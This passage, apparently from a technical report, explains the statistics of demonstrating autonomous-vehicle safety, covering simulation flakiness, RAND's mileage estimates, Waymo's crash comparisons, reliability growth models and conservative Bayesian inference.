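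The repeats still revealed a sensitivity to small differences that a single run might have missed. In the one failed jump, the vehicle stayed in the air 0.3 seconds longer than in the other jumps from the same state and rotated 12 degrees past the target.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the requested speed at random between 21 and 23 m/s. All 30 jumps reached the landing area with software that slowed the vehicle before the ramp, and none of 30 did without it. The upper bound on the failure rate with the software is 9.5%, but this applies only to that ramp and range of speeds.

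Many simulators give different results for identical inputs, and programmers call tests whose results vary in this way flaky. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list causes that include rounding errors, the order in which a computer handles simultaneous events, and delays in messages between programs. They cite research by Amini and colleagues on simulated driving, in which the more serious kind of flakiness affected up to 74% of tests in some configurations. Rerunning the tests changed the number of failures found.

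Some of this randomness belongs in a safety estimate. In one of Valle and colleagues' examples, a program assigns lifts to passengers using a partly random search. Its simulator is deterministic, so the variation in outcomes comes from the program and would also occur in a real building. In their other example, a small wheeled robot, the variation comes mainly from the simulator and the computers running it. Simulated runs may therefore include timing failures that would never happen on the real robot and miss others that would.

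To estimate a failure probability, engineers should generally run many different conditions once each. Suppose they instead run 100 conditions 100 times each, for 10,000 runs in total. If repeats of the same condition have a correlation of 0.9, those runs are equivalent to only about 111 independent trials. If they draw 10,000 conditions independently and run each once, all 10,000 trials are independent, and flakiness doesn't bias the estimate of the simulated failure rate.

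Debugging is different because engineers need to know whether they have fixed a particular failure. If a test fails in 30% of reruns, one clean rerun after a repair is poor evidence, since it would happen 70% of the time even if the repair did nothing. They need nine clean reruns in a row to reduce the chance of such a false pass below 5%. Valle and colleagues found that cutting a failing test down to its essential events often made the failure recur more reliably, which should reduce the number of reruns needed.

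### What the simulator leaves out

As on the track, even a million clean runs at a friction coefficient of 0.9 provide no information about a coefficient of 0.4. The engineers have to simulate low friction as well, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of tyres on a slippery road.

Testing on both sides of an untested condition may not be enough to show how large the error there could be. Mandrioli and Maggio sorted their videos by resolution and asked what would have happened if they had left one resolution out. For the compression strategy that did best overall, the largest file-size error occurred at 1080p and was 40% larger than at any other resolution, higher or lower, so a tester who skipped 1080p would have set the error limit too low.

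He and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a simulated result into three errors:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure rate + sampling error + error from modelling the system + error from modelling its surroundings

More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error. If errors in the brake model could add 0.6 percentage points to the failure probability and errors in the road model another 0.5, no number of simulated runs can support a claim that the failure probability is below 1%. The engineers have to improve the models or show with physical trials that these errors are smaller.

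### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, a standard for comparing a simulator with reality. A simulator meets the standard if the failure rates estimated from simulated and real trials differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence level. In their invented example, the tolerance is two percentage points, the confidence level is 95%, and a near miss counts as a failure.

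A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88. The probability that the true difference is within two points is 83%, so the simulator fails to reach the 95% needed to pass. Doubling the simulated runs to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs, and it just passes at 95%.

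The developers next run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find 1,415 near misses. The 95% interval for the near-miss rate in the simulator is 2.69% to 2.98%. If the real rate may differ from the simulated rate by up to two percentage points, the range for the real rate is about 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulated runs have not narrowed the estimate of the real rate. To narrow it, the developers would need to show that the two rates differ by much less, which would take many more road trials.

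The measure works worst for rare failures. If 500 real and 2,000 simulated scenarios all end without a failure, the two estimates agree perfectly, yet the real failure rate could still be 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample will usually contain no failures when failures are rare, and that a simulator can match that sample while being wrong in the same direction. They also note that two similar failure rates may come from very different failures. The comparison therefore needs supporting evidence about the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it. Adjusting a simulator until it passes is also a problem, much like restarting a track test after each failure, unless the developers check the final version against new road data.

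### Correcting simulated runs with paired real ones

Engineers can learn more from each physical trial by simulating the same trial. They record the friction, speed and distance in a real stop, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the two outcomes. If they choose the paired trials at random from the operating conditions, they can correct the average of a much larger set of simulated runs:

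corrected average = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

This works best for measurements such as stopping distance. Suppose stopping distances vary between roads with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the simulator reproduces most of that variation. In 25 pairs of real and simulated stops, the real car needs 0.6 metres more on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The engineers add 0.6 metres to the simulated average. The standard error of this correction is 0.4/√25, or 0.08 metres. Without the simulator, they would need about 1,400 real stops to measure the average that precisely.

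The saving is smaller for pass/fail results. Suppose the simulated car fails in 5% of 100,000 runs. In 400 pairs, both cars fail 14 times, only the real car fails ten times, and only the simulated car fails twice. The correction is (10 − 2)/400, or two percentage points. Adding it to the simulated 5% gives an estimated failure probability of 7%, with a 95% margin of about 1.7 points. The real car failed in 24 of the 400 trials, so the real trials alone would give 6% with a margin of about 2.3 points. Matching the smaller margin with real trials alone would take roughly 360 more of them. If the two cars had disagreed much more often, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than the one from the real trials alone.

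For a claim that failures are rare, pairing on pass/fail results saves no physical trials at all. Whenever the real car fails, the simulated car either fails too or passes, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability that only the real car fails

Even if the engineers knew that the simulated failure probability was exactly 0.1%, to support a 1% claim they would still have to show that the probability of the real car failing when the simulated car does not is at most 0.9%. This takes 332 paired trials with no such failure, whereas testing the real car without a simulator takes 299 trials with no failures. Engineers can use a simulator to choose which conditions to test on the track. To reduce the number of track tests for a pass/fail claim, they need further assumptions, for example that a tyre model checked at several friction levels is also accurate between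 them.

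## Road miles and operating records

Ordinary driving doesn't divide into trials with a defined start and end, as track testing does, so engineers who use road records count failures per kilometre or per hour. Statisticians call the distance or time driven the exposure. How much exposure a claim needs depends mostly on how rare the failure is. About a million kilometres may be enough for a claim about crashes that cause any injury, but a claim about deaths needs hundreds of millions.

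### Distance without a failure

Suppose a fleet has λ collisions per kilometre on average. Divide a distance *d* into *n* stretches so short that each can contain at most one collision. The chance of a collision in one stretch is λd/n, so the chance of driving the whole distance without one is

(1 − λd/n)ⁿ

As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−λd), which is the Poisson formula for zero events. The engineers want this chance to be at most α for a fleet exactly at the target rate:

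e^(−λd) ≤ α

d ≥ −ln(α) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is 2.996. Since 1/λ is the mean distance between collisions, the fleet has to drive about three times that distance without a collision, which is the rule of three applied to distance.

In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch cites German crash statistics that put the mean distance between collisions at 3.85 million km. An automated car would have to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it matches that figure. The required distance rises to 18.3 million km if the car has one collision and 24.2 million km if it has two, provided the engineers chose the longer distance before testing started.

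Like the formula for trials, this one assumes a constant failure rate and independent failures, so 1,000 cars driving 11,600 km each count the same as one car driving 11.6 million km. A faulty update can violate both assumptions, because it reaches every car in a fleet on the same day and could cause several collisions before anyone withdraws it.

### The RAND study

The best-known calculation of this kind is a 2016 report from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to answer three questions:

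1. How many miles without a failure would show that the failure rate is below a benchmark?
2. How many miles would it take to estimate the failure rate to within 20%?
3. How many miles would it take to show that the failure rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers?

The main benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the first question, dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

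Estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes 8.8 billion miles if deaths occur at the death rate of human drivers. The margin of error on a count of deaths is 1.96 times the square root of the count, so it shrinks to 20% of the count after (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths.

The third question also needs a decision about power. With *H* for the human death rate and λ for the automated cars' rate, both per 100 million miles, the distance for 95% confidence and 80% power is

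distance = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

If the cars were 20% better than human drivers, λ would be 0.872 and the required distance would be about 11.3 billion miles. If they were only 5% better, it would be 215 billion miles.

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
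| Estimate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock converted the distances into years by imagining 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would need 12.5 years to answer the first question about deaths, 400 to answer the second and about 500 to answer the third. They concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

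Several of their assumptions make the distances too short. They treated the human death rate as known exactly, although it changes from year to year and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They also treated deaths as independent, but one crash can kill several people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the first distance 214 to 272 million miles.

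A weaker claim would take fewer miles to support. Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which only have to show that the cars are not much worse than human drivers. If regulators tolerated a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, a fleet that was actually 20% better than human drivers could show that it met this limit in about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the original distance.

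*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, where about 99 deaths are expected, but large for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. For a 90% improvement, the bell-curve formula gives 70 million miles, which is too few because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson plan requires 435 million miles and allows at most one death.

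### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers had faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier, because their usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method can establish failure rates this low. The exposure formula shows why, since it requires the software to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on 1,000.

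Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Redundancy might reduce the amount of testing a safety claim needs. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each program to the level of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, which is possible with enough computers.

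But the claim that the two programs fail independently is itself extreme. If one failure in 1,000 affects both programs, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, the programs fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Ruling that out by experiment again takes three billion hours. Butler and Finelli make this point in a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and add that subjective arguments for independence aren't strong enough to replace the experiment.

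Other engineers replied that measuring reliability is still worthwhile. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined reliability predictions with safety criteria and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that this increased trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He says that engineers who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce the risk. Both replies are better arguments for measuring the failure rates that testing can reach than for claiming one failure in a billion hours, which would still require three billion hours.

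Road deaths are common enough that driving records can feasibly test a claim about their rate. The 2013 US death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph, so the target is some 270 times less demanding than the one for aircraft. Showing that cars meet it would take 11 million hours of driving without a death. That is too much for a test programme but feasible for a commercial fleet of several thousand cars.

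### Waymo's record to June 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It had reported 170.7 million through December 2025, a figure that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) quotes. The fleet therefore adds about 17 million miles a month, and in about six weeks it drives as far as RAND's hypothetical fleet would in a year.

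Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are two-sided and assume the human figures are exact. The last column gives the distance that would have been enough to match human drivers if no such crash had occurred.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) | Miles needed with no such crash |
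|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) | 0.8 million |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) | 14 million |

Chance can't explain the difference for these three outcomes. Even the serious-injury result is conclusive, though it rests on three crashes, because human drivers would have had many more.

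Waymo's record is less conclusive for single cities. In Atlanta, it had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record. The evidence is also inconclusive for some crash types. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the difference is not statistically significant.

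Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about them. Its fleet has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's first answer. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance. RAND's answer requires a record with no deaths, and one death raises the distance to 435 million miles. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate, an exact test with 80% power would need about 580 million miles, which the fleet would reach around the beginning of 2028 at its current pace.

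Results for more severe crashes became available at higher mileages. Waymo wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles with a test driver on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences only in minor collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives two later comparisons. At 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with any injury was 80% below the human rate. By 56.7 million miles, researchers could divide the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections.

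An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports these results. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even scrapes to the federal regulator, so the researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

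The crash count alone gives an interval of about 60% to 76% for the reduction. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep adds uncertainty, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%, but the studies aren't fully independent because both rely on Waymo's reports and mileage.

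The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven too few miles to support a conclusion. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other companies because they don't publish their driverless miles.

### Matching human drivers to the fleet

Each of these percentages depends on the human benchmark as much as on the fleet. A national average would be a poor benchmark, because human drivers crash far more often in some places than in others. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

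To build it, Waymo starts with police records and estimates of distance driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's share of miles there:

benchmark = Σ (fleet's share of miles in each cell × human crash rate in that cell)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet drives 70% of its miles downtown, the right benchmark for it is 6.2.

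A fleet's crash rate must also use the same unit as the benchmark it is compared with. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so comparing it with the crash figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

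The largest adjustment is for unreported injury crashes. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the estimated number of injury crashes for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696. The reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%, but the estimate of prevented crashes would fall from 841 to about 510. In September 2026 Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but 841 is a central estimate of prevented crashes, not a lower limit.

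Matching by place leaves other differences uncorrected. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because its data on human driving are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient or too strict depending on when the taxis are busiest. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison can't show whether the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive person.

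Two other possible explanations for the reductions look weak. One is that Waymo's cars are newer than most, but in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, comparing them with recent models changed the reduction in injury claims only from 92% to 90%. The other is that the cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people on board to injure. But crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

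Professional drivers allow a closer match. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used records of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco on roads with limits of up to 35 mph. These drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. The researchers assumed that one of the two drivers in a typical crash is to blame, so they doubled this to 170,054 miles per at-fault crash. A driverless fleet would therefore need about 510,000 miles without such a crash.

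By February 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles in the city and had 21 crashes. The researchers judged Waymo at fault in five, at most two of which carried a meaningful risk of injury. Two such crashes give a lower bound of about 197,000 miles per crash, just above the human figure, but a third would have reduced it to 160,000, below the human figure. The result depends on how the researchers read a few short crash reports, some of which didn't record the speed.

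### Miles in places without snow

None of the five cities in Waymo's data has appreciable snowfall, and the comparison excludes freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The 271 million miles are a very large sample of driving within those limits, but they include almost no driving in snow, and no finite density ratio can extend the result to a condition missing from the record.

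Safety engineers raised this point as soon as the RAND report appeared. On a mailing list, Peter Bishop noted that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to drive them "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, which has snowy winters. If human drivers there had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on snow, the same rate as Waymo's overall benchmark, it would take about 800,000 miles on snow without an injury crash to show that Waymo matches them. A fleet that spends 5% of its time on snow would have to drive about 16 million miles in total to reach that number.

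As with the braking car, a good overall average can hide a problem on snow. Suppose the fleet has its usual 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on clear roads and drives 5% of its miles on snow. Its average would stay below 3.77 even if its crash rate on snow were 90 times as high. To find out whether the cars are safe on snow, engineers therefore have to record the road surface and count the snow miles separately.

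### Restarting the count after an update

Burton points out that testing must start again from zero after every change to the system or its environment, and developers change their software constantly. Strictly, the 11.6 million collision-free kilometres support a claim only about the software version that drove them.

Waymo pools the road data from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that researchers have long done the same for other safety technology, that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet is growing, and that splitting the data by version would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo has affected road safety, but less so for judging a new release. Waymo accepts this distinction and evaluates each release separately before it goes on the road.

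If the company issued a new version every month, each would drive 16 million miles. That would be plenty for a claim about injury crashes, since human drivers would have about 60 over that distance and the fleet about 11. It would barely be enough for serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would have 3.4 and a version would pass only if it had none. A claim about deaths would take 17 months without a death or a change to the software.

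Engineers can give earlier miles partial credit if they can limit the harm an update could do. Suppose they can justify the claim that the new version has at most *c* times the collision rate of the old one. If the new version's rate is λ, the old one's was at least λ/c, so the chance that neither had a collision is at most

e^(−λ × (new distance + old distance / c))

Each old kilometre therefore counts as 1/c of a new one. With *c* at 2, ten million km without a collision on the old version count as five million, and the new version needs 6.6 million more instead of 11.6 million. The old record can't supply *c*. It has to come from somewhere else, such as an analysis of what changed or repeated simulations with both versions. (Engineers can also express this kind of judgement as a prior belief about the new version's safety.)

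### Reliability growth and disengagements

Reliability growth models go further and assume that a system improves in a regular way as developers find and correct faults. In the common power-law model, the expected number of failures after a distance *t* is

failures = a × tᵇ

The exponent *b* is below 1 if the system is improving. With *b* at 0.5 and 100 failures in the first million miles, the average is one failure per 10,000 miles, but the model estimates the current rate at one per 20,000. It also predicts another 100 failures over the next three million miles. The estimate uses all the early miles, even though the software has changed since.

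Crashes are too rare for researchers to fit such a curve, so they usually use disengagements, when a car's automated system hands over control or the test driver takes it. California requires companies that test automated cars to report these every year. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) analyses four manufacturers' reports and the monthly mileage of each car. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public collection of reliability data, names the four as Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox.

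Real records don't always follow the power law. When Jäger and colleagues fitted it to Waymo disengagements caused by software, it fitted poorly. The rate rose and then fell sharply after about six months, whereas a power-law rate can only move in one direction. Disengagements caused by faulty perception settled at about one per car every four years instead of declining, and when the researchers measured by distance, the rate rose in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. Waymo hadn't published its software versions, so nobody could tell which updates had helped. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use the model for forecasts.

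Butler and Finelli had already rejected reliability growth models for life-critical software because the models still require excessive testing. A curve fitted to failures that occur every few thousand hours is weak evidence about faults that appear once in a billion hours. The rare faults may have a different cause, and correcting the common ones doesn't remove them.

Growth models and disengagement records are more useful for planning tests with a modest target. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the California data to develop methods for this. The Poisson formula shows why past records help. If the target is at most one disengagement per 10,000 miles, a plan that allows no disengagements takes 30,000 miles, and one that allows five takes 105,000. If earlier records suggest the true rate is one per 30,000 miles, the car has a 37% chance of passing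 the short plan and an 86% chance of passing the long one, so the longer plan is probably worth the extra driving.

Passing such a test would still be weak evidence of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the main problems with the California reports. They don't record what types of road the cars used, the technology changes between years and even within a year, and a company can change the threshold at which its system gives up control. A developer that made its cars hand over control less readily would report fewer disengagements, but the cars might crash more.

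## Using earlier evidence to reduce the number of trials

Engineers who use old disengagement records to choose a test plan still have to complete the whole plan, but they can also count earlier evidence towards the claim itself. Before the track tests, the braking car's makers have simulated it, reviewed its software and perhaps sold a similar model for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trials, and may cut the number of clean trials needed for a 1% claim from 299 to 75. Whether the shorter test is justified depends mostly on the quality of the earlier evidence, and 75 clean trials are a weak check on that quality.

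### Updating a belief about the failure probability

A prior distribution f(p) describes how plausible the engineers find each failure probability *p* before the test. After *n* trials with *k* failures, Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the chance of getting those results:

posterior(p) ∝ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × f(p)

The engineers scale the posterior so that it adds up to 1. The share at or below the target p₀ is the probability they assign to the car meeting the target.

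The uniform prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the car meets the target p₀ is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹. For a 1% target, this reaches 95% after 298 trials, one fewer than the classical 299. Unlike the classical 95%, this figure is the probability that this particular car meets the target, provided the prior is right.

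Before the test, the uniform prior gives the car only a 1% chance of meeting the target and a 50% chance of failing more than half the time, so it is less neutral than it may look. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1, and with it 191 clean trials are enough.

An optimistic prior can be enough to support the claim without any trials. A prior f(p) proportional to (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ has the same effect as *b* clean trials. With *b* at 200, the average failure probability is about 0.5% and the engineers need only 99 real trials. With *b* at 299, the average is 0.33% and they need none. Either prior might look reasonable to someone who chose it because it made the calculation easy. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that a complete prior often contains assumptions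 nobody can justify, and that these assumptions matter most when there are few or no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the car's failure probability is at most ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

1. Choose θ and ε, with ε below the target p₀.
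2. For any prior that fits, let *A* be the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over failure probabilities that meet the target, weighted by the prior, and *B* the same for those that miss it. After *n* clean trials, the belief in the claim is A/(A + B).
3. Make *A* as small as possible by placing all of θ at ε, where a clean record is less likely than at any lower failure probability.
4. Make *B* as large as possible by placing the remaining 1 − θ just above p₀. A car there misses the target but is more likely to produce a clean record than any worse car.

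The lowest belief that fits the assessor's statement is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

For a belief of 95%, the first term in the brackets must be at least 19 times the second, which gives

n ≥ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p₀)]

For a 1% target, the number of clean trials is:

| Prior confidence θ | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 512 | 569 | 1,021 |
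| 50% | 293 | 326 | 585 |
| 80% | 156 | 173 | 310 |
| 90% | 75 | 83 | 149 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method requires more than the classical 299 trials when the assessor's prior confidence, θ, is low or when ε is close to the target. With ε at 0, this happens when θ is below about 48%. With θ at 90%, it happens when ε is above about 0.75%. No number of trials can support a target below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to think the car is better than that.

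The number of trials needed is very sensitive to θ when θ is high. An assessor who is 94% confident that the car never fails needs only 20 clean trials, the number that gave an upper bound of 13.9% at the start. An assessor who is 95% confident needs none, because the prior alone supports the claim.

Using a partial prior can greatly increase the number of trials needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many correct responses a program needs before there is a 99% chance that it will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, it needs 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst case within each range, the number rose to 46,861 in one example.

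The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that the least favourable prior for an expected failure rate can be too optimistic for a claim that the rate is below a target. Engineers therefore can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

### When a trial fails

If ε is zero, θ is the probability that the car never fails. A single failure rules this out, so the guaranteed belief falls to zero and stays there however many clean trials follow. Raising ε alone doesn't help, because the least favourable prior can still assign θ to a failure probability of almost zero.

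Zhao and colleagues solve this by adding a floor, the lowest failure probability a car of this kind can have, since tyres sometimes burst, for example. With a floor of 0.01%, ε at 0.1% and θ at 90%, the braking car needs 539 trials in total if one fails, compared with 473 under the classical plan. Lowering the floor to 0.001% raises the total to 764. A lower floor allows for a better car, but a better car is less likely to fail, so it takes more trials to restore confidence after a failure.

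After a failure, engineers can extend a Bayesian test without the correction a classical test needs, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the results.

### Road deaths as an example

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the death rate of automated cars. Like RAND, they took the 2013 human death rate as the target and assumed a constant, independent risk per mile. They set ε at one-hundredth of the human rate and the floor at one death per thousand trillion miles.

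With θ at 90%, 69 million miles without a death are enough for a 95% belief that the cars match human drivers, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. With θ at 10%, 476 million miles are needed. After one death, the requirement under the same formula rises to about 1.6 billion miles even with θ at 90%, compared with 435 million for a classical plan that allows one death. Much of this increase comes from the extremely low floor.

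The saving is therefore largest for a developer that already has strong evidence and then sees no deaths. The figure of 69 million miles depends on being 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, a much stronger claim than the one under test.

### Confidence from gradual deployment

Engineers can ask whether the fleet will get through its next period of operation without a mishap, instead of bounding the failure probability. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this question to decide how fast a fleet can grow. The simplest version of their method starts with a probability *P* that the driving system has no faults that could cause a mishap.

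Suppose the fleet has completed *T* trips without a mishap and its owner wants to run *kT* more. For a faulty system with failure probability *q*, let u = (1 − q)ᵀ be the chance of the clean record so far. The chance that the next *kT* trips are also clean is

[P + (1 − P)uᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)u]

Nobody knows *u*, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. If *P* is 50% and the fleet has made 100 clean trips, the chance that the next 100 are also clean is at least 83%. Raising that lower bound to 95% requires a *P* of 82%.

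The table shows how much future operation different values of *P* support at 95%. In the last column, vehicles enter service at a constant rate, so the fleet uses up its permitted trips faster as it grows.

| Prior confidence *P* | Future trips, as a multiple of past trips | Future time, as a multiple of past time, for a growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
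| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

The last column follows because the total number of trips by such a fleet grows with the square of time. If the fleet can make *k* times as many further trips as it has already made, its total operating time can grow by a factor of √(k + 1), so the future share is √(k + 1) − 1.

In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap and *P* is 92%. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last the original five vehicles ten years but would last only about ten months if ten more vehicles joined every month. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, so that the supported period never falls below 15.4 months.

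A developer can plausibly be confident that a slow truck in a fenced-off mine has no dangerous faults, but this is much less plausible for a car on public roads. For the car, the team therefore replaces "no faults" with a very low failure rate and limits the method to early testing. They assume 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million km. At 10,000 km a month, such a car would have at most a 1% chance of an accident in 100 vehicle-months, which is small enough to ignore. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, each month without one in a single test car then supports three more vehicle-months.

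Gradual deployment limits the risk at each step, but it can't make up for a weak prior. If the safety claim covers 100 times as much operation as the fleet has completed, *P* has to be almost as high as the final confidence. The method also assumes that neither the vehicles nor their surroundings change. A single mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, which is reasonable in early testing but makes this version useless for a large fleet that will have some accidents.

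### Combining evidence about components and conditions

Engineers can also divide a rare event into more common ones and measure each separately. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do this for a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects:

collisions per km = obstacles per km × share of obstacles detected too late

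If the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and detects fewer than one in 1,000 of them too late, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If the engineers have 97.5% confidence in each of the first two bounds, they have at least 95% confidence in the collision rate, because the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%, the sum of the two 2.5% risks. This holds even if the two sets of data are related.

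The reduction in testing can be very large. For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 detection tests and 26,500 km of road surveys are enough. These amounts give each part of the test 80% power if obstacles and late detections are each half as common as the bounds allow. Testing the whole car with at least 80% power would take about 5.3 million km.

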